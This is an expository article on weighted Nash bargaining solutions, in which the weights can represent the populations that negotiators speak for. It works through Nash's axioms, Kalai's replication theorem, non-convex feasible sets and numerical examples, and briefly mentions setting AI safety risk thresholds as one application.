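# Weighted Nash bargaining between representatives of populations of different sizes

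## The bargaining problem and the difficulty of unequal constituencies

In economics and game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties could all gain from an agreement, prefer different agreements, and fall back on a known outcome if they fail to agree. A firm and a union negotiating a wage face such a problem, as do two states negotiating terms of trade. The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived for two parties in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Under this solution, the parties should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Economists later generalized it by raising each party's gain to an exponent, called its weight, so that some parties can count for more than others.

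Parties to a bargain often represent groups of very different sizes. Suppose three governments, representing 1,400 million, 350 million and 50 million people, must agree on a rule for dividing a yearly fund of 1,800 million dollars, which amounts to one dollar per inhabitant. The rule takes effect only if all three accept it. It could count each government equally or each person equally, and neither choice is plainly wrong. If governments count equally and are alike in every other respect, each receives 600 million dollars, which is about 43 cents per person in the largest country and 12 dollars per person in the smallest. If people count equally, everyone gets a dollar and the smallest government receives 50 million dollars, less than 3 percent of the fund, even though it can block the agreement just as the largest can.

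In *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2008) studied a closely related problem, in which committee members bargain on behalf of groups of people (constituencies) of different sizes. The members seek a general agreement, but under the committee's voting rule, any coalition large enough to win a vote could enforce its own. Laruelle and Valenciano used the Nash solution to work out which voting rule would be "neutral" in such a committee. The three governments have no such rule to adjust because each holds a veto, so any allowance for size has to enter the bargaining solution itself.

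The question also arises in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a way to check an AI system against a formal statement of what it must do and avoid. The approach has three components: a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs; a safety specification, which states the required properties in terms of that model; and a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of failure. For an automated medical research system, the specification might cap the harmfulness of the molecules it identifies. Mathematics cannot determine how low the cap should be, and the paper's definition leaves such risk criteria, ideally, to collective deliberation. If the people deliberating are delegates of countries or companies of unequal size, they are in the same position as the three governments. Ammann's *Safeguarded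 AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, accordingly lists bargaining solutions among the methods worth developing.

### Utility, disagreement and gain

Bargaining theorists measure what a party gets in utility, a number that represents the party's preferences. Nash used a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had developed to derive these numbers from choices among lotteries. For example, suppose a government likes rule A best, rule B second, and rule C least. Theorists can assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the government is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7.

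The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Any two numbers would have worked as long as A got the higher one, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both work for temperature. In Nash's notation, if *u* represents a party's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. The utilities of two parties are therefore not comparable as they stand. A gain of 5 for one government cannot be called smaller than a gain of 10 for another, because an analyst could stretch or shrink either scale without misrepresenting anyone's preferences.

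The feasible set consists of all the combinations of utilities that the parties can reach by agreement. Nash assumed that this set is bounded, includes its boundary, and is convex, which means that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. Convexity is a fairly mild assumption, since two parties who cannot choose between two agreements can toss a coin.

The disagreement point is the list of utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union during the accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join. An agreement needs the consent of both sides, so either side can bring about the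 disagreement point alone. A party's gain is its utility from an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point.

### Nash's four axioms

Before Nash, economists such as Edgeworth and Hicks regarded two-party bargaining as indeterminate (Serrano, 2004, *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*). They could rule out agreements that left someone worse off than disagreement or wasted an available gain, but many possible agreements remained. Nash stated conditions, or axioms, that a solution should meet and proved that exactly one solution meets them all.

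The first axiom is efficiency: the parties do not settle on an agreement if another would make both better off. The second, scale invariance, is that changing the unit or zero point of one party's utility must not change which agreement the parties choose. Nash built this into his treatment of utility, and later authors list it separately. In one version of Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate's utility rises in proportion to the tariff and the Union's falls in proportion to it, and the Nash solution is a tariff halfway along the scale. Doubling all the Union's utilities does not change this tariff. A change in a party's attitude to risk can change the agreement, because it alters the preferences themselves. When Kıbrıs makes the candidate more risk-averse by taking the square root of its utility, the tariff falls from a half to a third.

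The third axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that if the parties would choose a certain agreement from a large feasible set, they should also choose it from any smaller set within the first that still contains it. Nash reasoned that two parties who regard an agreement as a fair bargain among many possibilities should be willing to rule out some of the others in advance. Some dispute the axiom because one might expect a party that has lost its most favourable possibilities to settle for less. This controversy led Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky to propose a rival solution in 1975.

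The last axiom is symmetry. If both parties have the same utility at the disagreement point, and the utilities (*b*, *a*) are feasible whenever (*a*, *b*) are, then the solution must give both parties the same utility.

Together the four axioms single out the feasible agreement that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point, and neither party does worse than at that point. This is the symmetric Nash solution. With three or more parties the product simply has more factors, one for each party's gain. Nobody assumed the product, as Serrano stresses; it follows from the axioms.

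The proof shows where symmetry enters. In any bargaining problem, scale invariance lets us choose the units and zero points so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make every point on the line segment from it to (1, 1) feasible, and points on that segment close enough to (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2, so we can enclose it in a larger set that is symmetric between the parties and has part of that line as its upper edge. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for this larger set. Because the original set lies within the larger one and contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives makes (1, 1)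 the solution for the original set too.

Nash gave an example in which two people, Bill and Jack, barter goods. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, while Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, and the product is 60. These numbers do not show that Bill did better than Jack, because multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would change the gains to 12 and 50 without changing which goods are traded.

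### Dividing a sum of 1

A simpler case shows how much the disagreement point matters. Two parties have a sum of 1 to divide, and each values money in proportion to the amount. If they don't agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the first party gets *x* and the second gets 1 − *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.5, so the parties divide the sum equally.

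Now let the first party have 0.4 if there is no agreement, while the second still has nothing. The disagreement point is (0.4, 0), and the product becomes (*x* − 0.4)(1 − *x*). An equal division gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and giving the first party 0.6 gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The product is largest at *x* = 0.7, where it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the solution is (0.7, 0.3). The agreement adds 0.6 to the 0.4 the first party would have had without it, and each party gets half of that gain. Vohra and Ray (2025) call this property "split-the-difference" in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*.

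A party can therefore do well under the symmetric solution because it has less to lose if talks fail. A government with 1.4 billion citizens may be in that position, perhaps because a large home market makes it less dependent on a deal, but its advantage then comes from the disagreement point. A small, rich state that could manage equally well without a deal would have the same advantage.

The 0.4 might be the first party's disagreement utility, which it receives while the talks go on, or an outside option, which it can take only by leaving the talks for good. Vohra and Ray treat the two differently, and credit Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who studied outside options experimentally in 1989, with first making the case for doing so. If the first party gets nothing during the talks but could leave and take 0.4 elsewhere, its threat to leave is not credible against an offer of 0.5, and the equal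 division stands. With an outside option of 0.6, the threat would be credible, and the other side would have to offer 0.6. If the 0.6 were instead its disagreement utility, the first party would get 0.8.

### Why symmetry is the axiom in dispute

A bargaining problem in Nash's sense consists only of a feasible set and a disagreement point, so two negotiations that share both must have the same solution, however else they differ. Kıbrıs notes that this property, known as welfarism, has drawn criticism. Suppose a government of 1,400 million people and a government of 50 million divide a sum of 1, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Formally, this is the same problem that the two individuals faced above, and by symmetry and efficiency each government gets 0.5. Population doesn't enter the calculation in the tariff example either, although the European Union has several hundred million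 inhabitants and any candidate country has far fewer.

Scale invariance rules out the most obvious way to account for population, which is to multiply the larger government's utility by the number of people it represents. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Multiplying one party's gain by 1,400 million multiplies that product by the same factor at every feasible agreement, so the same agreement still maximizes it. The method would work if the parties maximized the sum of their utilities, because the larger government would then dominate the total.

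Whether equal treatment of the two governments is a fault depends on what the solution is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes a positive reading, on which the solution describes the agreement that bargainers will reach, from a normative one, on which it recommends an agreement as an arbitrator would. Nash defended symmetry on the positive reading, as an expression of "equality of bargaining skill". An ambassador from a small country may be as skilled as one from a large country, so on this reading population matters only if it changes what a delegate can do in the negotiation. Serrano describes the axiom as "equal treatment of equals", which is closer to a principle of fairness. This makes the difficulty sharper, because an arbitrator who applies the axiom treats the two representatives as equals even though one speaks for 28 times as many people as the other, and nothing in the formal problem could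 support treating them as unequal.

Without symmetry, the other axioms still imply that the parties maximize a product of their gains, each raised to some positive exponent, or weight. Vohra and Ray show, in a setting that also allows for threats by coalitions, that symmetry forces the exponents to be equal. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) presents Nash's original solution as the special case of equal weights. Economists usually interpret unequal weights as differences in bargaining power, as Kıbrıs and *Rational Bargaining* (2026) do. But Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the solutions with unequal weights are exactly those that arise from the symmetric solution through replication, which replaces a party with several identical copies of itself. A weight could therefore also represent a number of people.

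## What a weight does in the weighted Nash solution

In the weighted Nash solution, each party *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ greater than zero. Let *g*ᵢ stand for the party's gain, *u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ. Among the feasible agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the solution is the one that maximizes

*g*₁^*w*₁ × *g*₂^*w*₂ × … × *g*ₙ^*w*ₙ.

Suppose two parties divide a sum of 1, get nothing if they disagree, and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted product is 0.5 if they divide the sum equally, 0.606 if party 1 gets 0.8 and party 2 gets 0.2, and 0.580 if party 1 gets 0.9 and party 2 gets 0.1. The division (0.8, 0.2) maximizes the weighted product.

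Only the ratios between the weights matter. Weights of 4 and 1 lead to the same agreement as 0.8 and 0.2, because multiplying both weights by 5 raises the whole product to the fifth power, which doesn't change how it ranks agreements. Theorists therefore usually scale the weights to sum to 1. They also often use the logarithm of the product, *w*₁ log *g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ log *g*ₙ, which ranks agreements in the same order. If the feasible set is convex, exactly one agreement maximizes this sum, as *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) states for any number of parties.

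### What remains when symmetry goes

The weighted product first arose from a harder problem than Nash's, in which the parties do not know everything relevant about each other. Harsanyi and Selten (1972) studied this problem in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, and their axioms led to the maximization of a generalized Nash product. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit them with the first axiomatic treatment of the weighted solutions and Kalai with a much simpler one. Kalai returned to two parties with a fixed disagreement point and asked which solutions satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry.

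Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, restate the result using a standard problem where the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible gains are all pairs that add up to at most 1. Without the symmetry axiom, the parties need not split the gains equally. Suppose a solution gives party 1 a gain of 0.7 and party 2 a gain of 0.3. This one division and the other axioms then determine the solution to every other convex problem, as follows.

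In any such problem, one agreement maximizes *g*₁^0.7 × *g*₂^0.3. By scale invariance, we can change the units so that this agreement is at (0.7, 0.3). The curve of constant weighted product through that point has a slope of −1 there, so it is tangent to the line *g*₁ + *g*₂ = 1. By the same convexity argument as in Nash's proof, no feasible point lies above the line. The feasible set therefore lies inside that of the standard problem and contains the agreement chosen there. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (0.7, 0.3) is also the solution of this problem, and reversing the change of units gives the solution in the original utilities.

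The same steps work for any other split, and for *n* parties who divide a sum of 1 in the proportions *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* derives the same formula differently. Suppose a solution always chooses the best agreement according to some complete and continuous ranking. Changing the units of utility multiplies gains by constants, which adds constants to their logarithms. Scale invariance therefore requires that the ranking of any two agreements stay the same when the same amounts are added to the log gains of both. Only a weighted sum of log gains meets this requirement and also favours agreements that are better for everyone.

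The axioms thus determine the form of the rule but not the weights. Anbarci and Sun point out that neither Harsanyi and Selten's axioms nor Kalai's contain a parameter that selects one weighted solution. Qin and colleagues trace the usual interpretation of the weights as bargaining power to Martin Shubik in 1959. Weights based on population would need a separate justification.

The efficiency axiom can also be dropped. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) replaces it with strict individual rationality, which requires every party to gain from the agreement. Suppose a solution chose the gains (2, 3) although (4, 3) was feasible. Halving party 1's utilities turns (4, 3) into (2, 3), so the shrunken problem still contains the original choice. The shrunken problem also lies within the original one, provided that parties can always accept less. Independence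 of irrelevant alternatives then makes (2, 3) the solution of the shrunken problem, but scale invariance makes it (1, 3). This contradiction shows that the solution cannot leave a possible gain unused. Roth's argument does not use symmetry and holds for any number of parties, and *A characterization of the asymmetric Nash solution* (2015) derives the weighted solutions from an even weaker requirement. Anyone who accepts scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and strict individual rationality is therefore committed to a weighted Nash solution with some set of weights.

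### The rate at which a weight trades gains

Suppose two parties move a short way along the frontier, the outer edge of the feasible set, so that party 1 gains a little and party 2 loses a little. The logarithm of the weighted product rises by *w*₁ times party 1's proportional increase and falls by *w*₂ times party 2's proportional decrease. At the solution the two effects cancel out. If the frontier is smooth, this gives the first-order condition

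−d*g*₂/d*g*₁ = (*w*₁/*w*₂) × (*g*₂/*g*₁),

in which the left-hand side is the amount party 2 loses for each unit that party 1 gains.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a move in party 1's favour raises the weighted product as long as each 1 percent increase in party 1's gain lowers party 2's gain by less than 4 percent. If the parties divide a sum of 1 equally, shifting 0.005 to party 1 raises its gain by 1 percent and lowers party 2's by 1 percent, so the product rises. At (0.8, 0.2), raising party 1's gain by 1 percent takes a shift of 0.008, which lowers party 2's gain by 4 percent, so shifting more to party 1 no longer raises the product. The weights thus set a rate of exchange between percentage changes in the parties' gains. Percentages have no units, so these changes can be compared even though the utilities themselves cannot.

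For *n* parties and a convex feasible set, the corresponding condition is that no other feasible agreement produces a positive weighted average of percentage changes in the parties' gains. This guarantees a party with weight *w* at least the fraction *w* of the most it could gain from any agreement acceptable to all. Suppose, for example, that the best agreement for a party with a weight of 0.2 leaves the others with no gain. Switching to it would reduce the gains of the others, whose combined weight is 0.8, by 100 percent. To keep the weighted average from being positive, the party's own gain can rise by at most 400 percent, so it must already have at least a fifth of its best possible gain.

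For two parties, Anbarci and Sun interpret this minimum as each party's expected utility from a lottery. The lottery makes one party dictator, with each party's chance equal to its weight, and the dictator may impose its favourite agreement so long as the other does no worse than at the disagreement point. Anbarci and Sun proved that guaranteeing each party at least this minimum, together with independence of irrelevant alternatives, characterizes the weighted Nash solution for each weight. Because their axiom already includes the weight, it does not help to choose one.

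### Straight and curved frontiers

If the parties' gains can be any amounts that sum to at most 1, each party's gain equals its weight. For the three governments that share a fund, weights proportional to population are about 0.778, 0.194 and 0.028. If each government values money in proportion to the amount, these weights produce the division that gives everyone a dollar.

The match between weight and gain depends on the frontier being straight. Suppose instead that the squares of two parties' gains can sum to at most 1, so that the frontier is a quarter circle. Each party could still gain 1 if the other gained nothing, but compromises now yield more, and both could gain 0.707 at once. On this frontier, party 2 loses *g*₁/*g*₂ for each unit that party 1 gains. Setting this equal to (*w*₁/*w*₂) × (*g*₂/*g*₁) gives *g*₁²/*g*₂² = *w*₁/*w*₂, so each party's gain is the square root of its weight.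 Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 yield gains of 0.447 and 0.894, so a party with a quarter of the other's weight gets half of the other's gain.

A frontier of this shape arises when two parties divide a sum of money and each one's utility is the square root of the money it receives. They still get 0.2 and 0.8 of the money, so a party's weight can equal its share of the money without equalling its share of the utilities.

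The result is different if only party 1 has square-root utility and party 2 values money in proportion to the amount. If party 1 receives *x*, the weighted product is *x*^(*w*₁/2) × (1 − *x*)^*w*₂, as if party 1 were not risk-averse and had half the weight. With equal weights, party 1 receives a third of the money, just as the risk-averse candidate country in Kıbrıs's example ended up with a tariff of a third. It would need twice party 2's weight to get half. Two parties with equal weights may therefore receive unequal sums, and we cannot tell from a single observed division whether weight or attitude to risk explains it.

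Weights matter only where interests conflict. If one agreement gives every party the most it could get, that agreement maximizes the weighted product whatever the weights are.

### Choosing from a short list

Real negotiators often choose among a few complete proposals. Suppose two parties have three options, with gains of (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), and cannot mix them. Then (0.6, 0.5) beats (0.2, 0.9) when *w*₁ log 3 exceeds *w*₂ log 1.8, which requires party 1's weight to be above about 0.349. It beats (0.9, 0.1) when *w*₂ log 5 exceeds *w*₁ log 1.5, which requires party 1's weight to be below about 0.799. The middle option therefore wins whenever party 1's weight is between those two values.

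| Party 1's weight | Party 1's gain, straight frontier | Party 1's gain, quarter circle | Party 1's gain, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.447 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.592 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.6 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.889 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.9 |

Doubling party 1's weight from 0.35 to 0.70 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.79 to 0.80 cuts party 2's gain from 0.5 to 0.1. It would help the parties to find the weights at which the solution changes before arguing over exact values, because they may disagree about whether a weight should be 0.4 or 0.7 and still agree on the proposal.

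Lotteries would remove the jumps. If the parties can agree to draw lots among the three options, the frontier consists of the straight segments that join them. The middle option is then chosen with certainty only when party 1's weight is between about 0.545 and 0.615. At a weight of 0.80, the solution is a lottery with a 60 percent chance of (0.9, 0.1) and a 40 percent chance of (0.6, 0.5). This gives party 2 an average gain of 0.26, compared with 0.1 without the lottery.

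The guaranteed minimum also depends on lotteries. At a weight of 0.3, party 1 should get at least 0.3 of its best possible gain of 0.9, which is 0.27. It gets only 0.2 if the outcome must come from the list, but would get 0.33 if lotteries were allowed.

### Feasible sets that are not convex

A short list is an extreme case of a feasible set that is not convex, but such sets can also arise when the parties have a continuous range of agreements. Qin and colleagues discuss two firms that agree on how much each will produce but cannot pay each other. One firm has no production costs, and the other has costs of 10 per unit. Alone in the market, the low-cost firm would earn 100 and the high-cost firm 25. The high-cost firm can profit only by producing, which is inefficient, so each gain in its profit reduces the other firm's profit by a larger amount. The frontier therefore curves inward. With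 equal weights, the Nash product is largest when the low-cost firm earns about 42.4 and the high-cost firm about 11.9. Tossing a coin for the whole market would give them 50 and 12.5 on average, which is better for both. But the firms may have good reason not to rely on a coin toss, since the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

Even so, this problem has exactly one weighted solution for each weight. Qin and colleagues proved that, for two parties, this happens if and only if the feasible set is what they call log-convex. Roughly, this means that taking logarithms of the gains makes the set convex, with no straight sloping stretch on its frontier. The duopoly meets this condition. Another of their examples does not, because its frontier runs straight from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.2), has a sharp inward kink there, and then runs straight to (0, 1). When party 1's weight is about 0.5609,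 the agreements (0.56, 0.13) and (0.21, 0.44) are both solutions. A slightly higher weight gives party 1 about 0.56, and a slightly lower one gives it about 0.21.

A compromise that looks like the obvious choice can depend entirely on a tie-breaking rule that is separate from the weights. In their survey *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) consider the options (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), which tie under equal weights because each has a product of 36. They describe a rule that breaks the tie by comparing each party's gain with the most that party could have had. The party that does worse by this measure gets half of its maximum under (6, 6) and a third under either of the others, so (6, 6) wins. Without such a rule, (6, 6) would never be the sole winner, because the solution is (9, 4) if party 1 has even slightly more weight than party 2, and (3, 12) if it has slightly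 less.

Theorists have dealt with ties in two ways, one of which is to require a single answer. Lin Zhou showed in 1997 that any solution that always selects one agreement and satisfies strict individual rationality, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives must select a maximizer of some weighted product. Qin, Tan and Wong showed in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2023) how such a solution breaks ties on a family of non-convex problems. It maximizes a weighted product with different weights among the tied agreements, and repeats this until only one is left.

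The alternative is to accept a set of answers. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* weakens the set-valued counterpart of independence of irrelevant alternatives, partly because the bargaining power of real negotiators is often hard to reduce to a single number. One of the resulting solutions uses a range of weights and discards an agreement only if some other agreement has a higher weighted product under every weight in the range. Suppose the parties who face the three-option list agree only that party 1's weight should be between 0.3 and 0.7. The option (0.9, 0.1) is discarded because (0.6, 0.5) has a higher weighted product throughout that range, while (0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) both remain. If the parties can narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.7, only (0.6, 0.5) remains. Another solution in this class discards an agreement only if an alternative is better for everyone or raises the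 product by more than a fixed proportion. Every coarse solution includes all the agreements that some weighted Nash solution would choose, so it is a less decisive version of the same rule.

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, relaxed the axiom differently, requiring consistency between two problems only when each party's highest attainable utility is the same in both. The chosen agreement can then respond to shifts in bargaining power when those maximums change. The solutions still use weighted products, but each utility is measured as a fraction of that party's maximum.

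### Why population cannot be a multiplier

Multiplying a party's gain by a positive constant changes neither the symmetric nor the weighted Nash solution. Adding up citizens' gains, the most natural way of counting people, therefore does not give a larger population more influence on the solution. A government's total gain is its average citizen's gain times a fixed number of citizens, so neither solution depends on whether the government maximizes its citizens' total or average gain.

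In a rule that adds utilities, a small difference in weights can have too large an effect. *Rational Bargaining* characterizes a weighted version of the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each party's utility to a common range and then maximizes a sum. When two parties with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 divide a sum of 1, the weighted sum is largest if party 1 takes everything. The weighted Nash solution would give them 0.51 and 0.49. The two rules also differ in which axioms characterize their weighted versions. For the relative utilitarian solution, dropping the symmetry axiom is not enough, and *Rational Bargaining* adds further axioms, including one that ensures continuity.

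Rejecting scale invariance would not be enough to let an arbitrator multiply utilities by population, because the arbitrator would still need a common unit of utility. In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of subjects. The subjects conformed to symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives but constantly violated scale invariance, possibly because they compared their utilities whenever they could. This is some evidence against the Nash solution, weighted or not, as a description of such bargaining, but it does not provide the common unit.

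### Votes and disagreement points

A weight also differs from a share of the votes. If the three governments decided by majority vote, with votes proportional to population, the largest would have 78 percent of the votes and could award itself the entire fund. With a weight of 0.778, it gets 78 percent of the fund, because every party still has to consent. In the three-option list, a party with 70 percent of the votes would impose its favourite, (0.9, 0.1), whereas a party with a weight of 0.7 gets (0.6, 0.5). Unlike a majority vote, the weighted product reflects how much the losing side would lose.

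A better disagreement point can give a party the same share as a higher weight. With equal weights, a party with 0.4 to fall back on gets 0.7 of a sum of 1, as before. It would also get 0.7 with no fallback and a weight of 0.7. But if the sum doubles to 2, the party gets 1.2, or 60 percent, with the fallback and 1.4, or 70 percent, with the weight. The fallback adds a fixed amount before the parties divide the rest, while the weight applies only to what the agreement adds, so even a large weight is worth little when the agreement adds little.

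One party's better fallback can therefore offset the other's greater weight. Suppose party 1 has a fallback of 0.4 and a weight of 0.2. It gets 0.12 of the 0.6 that the agreement adds, and so ends up with 0.52, more than party 2's 0.48. So a small, rich state may do better than a populous, poor one even if the weights favour the populous one.

### The disagreement floor and very small weights

No party ends up below its disagreement point, however small its weight, because the weighted Nash solution considers only agreements that leave everyone at least as well off as at that point. If some agreement would benefit everyone, the solution also gives every party a gain, because the product is zero when any party gains nothing. On the straight frontier, for example, a party with a weight of 0.001 gains 0.001. But if failure to agree would be a disaster for a party, the solution may leave it only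 slightly better off than in that disaster.

How fast a party's gain shrinks as its weight falls depends on the frontier. On the quarter circle, a weight of 0.01 still yields a gain of 0.1, and the weight must fall to 0.0001 before the gain falls to 0.01. On the three-option list, party 1's gain never falls below 0.2, because party 2's favourite option gives party 1 that much. In general, as party 1's weight approaches zero, the solution approaches party 2's favourite among the agreements that leave party 1 no worse off than having no agreement. Anbarci and Sun identify this limit with an arrangement in labour economics in which a firm, with weight 1, posts a wage and a worker, with weight 0, can only accept or reject it.

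A weight of exactly zero has a different effect from a very small one. Any positive gain raised to the power zero equals 1, so the party's gain no longer affects the product. Suppose the options are (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 1). With any positive weight for party 1, the solution is (0.5, 1). With a weight of zero the two options tie, so (0.1, 1) could be chosen, which would leave party 1 with 0.4 less and party 2 no better off. Xu and Yoshihara (2011), in *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, allow zero weights as long as at least one weight is positive, but in their 2020 survey they require all weights to be positive.

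Xu and Yoshihara's 2011 paper also describes a lexicographic rule, which maximizes one party's utility and considers the next party's only to break ties. This rule avoids the waste in the example and satisfies scale invariance, but it fails strict individual rationality because, when two parties divide a sum of 1, it gives everything to the party that comes first. If a bargaining rule gave zero weight to every constituency below a certain size, those constituencies could consent to an agreement and gain nothing from it, even if the rule broke ties in this way.

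## Whole-number weights as copies of a player

Multiplying a party's gain by its population does not change the Nash solution, but adding copies of that party to the bargaining can. Kalai proved that giving two parties whole-number weights *p* and *q* leads to the same agreement as replacing them with *p* identical copies of party 1 and *q* identical copies of party 2 and applying the symmetric Nash solution. The exponent on each party's gain is then the number of copies of that party.

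Francis Edgeworth had used copies to study markets in 1881, as had Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf in 1963. William Thomson and Terje Lensberg mention this history in *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989). They knew of nobody but Kalai who had applied the method to bargaining problems in which every party must consent.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a two-party problem with a convex feasible set and a disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂). Now suppose that *p* people have exactly party 1's preferences and *q* people have exactly party 2's. All of them sit at the table, and an agreement needs everyone's consent. They choose among the same agreements as before, so an agreement that gave the original parties (*u*₁, *u*₂) now gives *u*₁ to every copy of party 1 and *u*₂ to every copy of party 2. The enlarged feasible set therefore consists of all lists of the form

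(*u*₁, …, *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*₂),

with *u*₁ appearing *p* times and *u*₂ appearing *q* times, where (*u*₁, *u*₂) is feasible in the original problem. The new disagreement point lists *d*₁ *p* times and *d*₂ *q* times.

This set is bounded and includes its boundary because the original set has both properties. It is also convex, since the midpoint of two such lists is the list for the midpoint of the two original agreements. The symmetric Nash solution for *p* + *q* parties therefore selects exactly one list.

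Copies of the same party get equal utility in that list, as they do in every feasible list. They would also get equal utility in the solution if the feasible set included unequal treatment, provided that the set is convex and that swapping two copies of the same party in a feasible list always gives a feasible list. Suppose the solution gave one copy a gain of 0.3 and another copy of the same party a gain of 0.1. Swapping them would give another feasible list with the same product. The average of the two lists would also be feasible, because the set is convex, and it would give both copies 0.2. Their gains would then multiply to 0.04 instead of 0.03, so the unequal list could not have been the solution.

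With equal gains for all copies of a party, the product of all *p* + *q* gains collapses to

*g*₁^*p* × *g*₂^*q*.

So the symmetric solution for all the copies is the weighted solution for the two original parties, with weights *p*/(*p* + *q*) and *q*/(*p* + *q*).

This argument still uses the symmetry axiom, but applies it to the people instead of to the two parties. The parties' unequal weights follow from treating the people equally. The same steps work for any number of parties. For the three governments that share a fund, we can use one copy for every 50 million inhabitants, which gives 28, 7 and 1 copies. Each of the 36 copies gets 50 million dollars of the 1,800 million.

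### Four copies against one

Suppose five neighbours share a heating system and must agree on a single temperature between 18 and 23 degrees. Four of them like it warm, and each one's utility rises in a straight line from 0 at 18 degrees to 1 at 23. The fifth likes it cool, with utility falling from 1 to 0 over the same range. If they don't agree, the heating stays off and everyone gets 0.

Let *x* be the gain of each neighbour who likes it warm. The product of the five gains is *x*⁴(1 − *x*). At 20.5 degrees, halfway along the range, it is 0.031. At 22 degrees, where *x* = 0.8, it is 0.082, and at 22.5 degrees it falls to 0.066. The product is largest at 22 degrees, where the four neighbours gain 0.8 each and the fifth gains 0.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produced the same division between two parties.

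With only one neighbour on each side, the solution would be 20.5 degrees. Three extra neighbours on the warm side raise it by 1.5 degrees, but each one adds less than the one before. With nine neighbours against one, the solution would be 22.5 degrees, and with ninety-nine against one, 22.95. No number of copies brings the temperature to 23, because the solution always leaves the single neighbour on the cool side some gain.

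One extra copy can matter much more when the parties choose from a short list. With the earlier list of three options and no lotteries, a fourth copy of party 1 raises its weight from 0.75 to 0.8, which is just enough to cut party 2's gain from 0.5 to 0.1.

### Fractions and irrational weights

Any weights that are fractions correspond to whole numbers of copies. For example, weights of 0.35 and 0.65 give 7 copies of party 1 and 13 of party 2.

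No finite number of copies produces an irrational weight, such as 1/√2 (about 0.70711), but as *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* notes, such weights arise as limits of replications. For example, we can use 7 copies of party 1 against 3 of party 2, then 71 against 29, then 707 against 293, and so on. When the two parties divide a sum of 1, party 1's gain is 0.7, then 0.71, then 0.707, and it approaches 1/√2.

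The same happens on any convex feasible set. At each step, the selected agreement maximizes the weighted product among feasible agreements. Because the product changes only slightly when the weights do, any limit of the selected agreements has a weighted product, under the irrational weight, at least as high as that of the solution for that weight. The solution is the only maximizer, so the limit must be the solution. This step is unnecessary when the weights count people, because populations are whole numbers.

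### What the theorem assumes about a constituency

The theorem assumes that the members of a constituency have identical interests, share a disagreement outcome, and can each refuse an agreement. A real constituency can be very different, as Ireland's vote on the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the European Union, shows. The Irish government signed the treaty in 2007 along with the governments of the other 26 member states, but about 53 percent of Irish voters rejected it in a referendum in June 2008.

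To have identical interests, the members must rank all agreements, and all lotteries over them, in the same way. Their utility numbers can differ in units because the solution is scale invariant. Irish voters did not share a ranking, since 47 percent wanted the treaty and 53 percent did not. Raising a single Irish gain to the power of the population would represent only one side of that vote, or some compromise between the two that the theorem does not provide.

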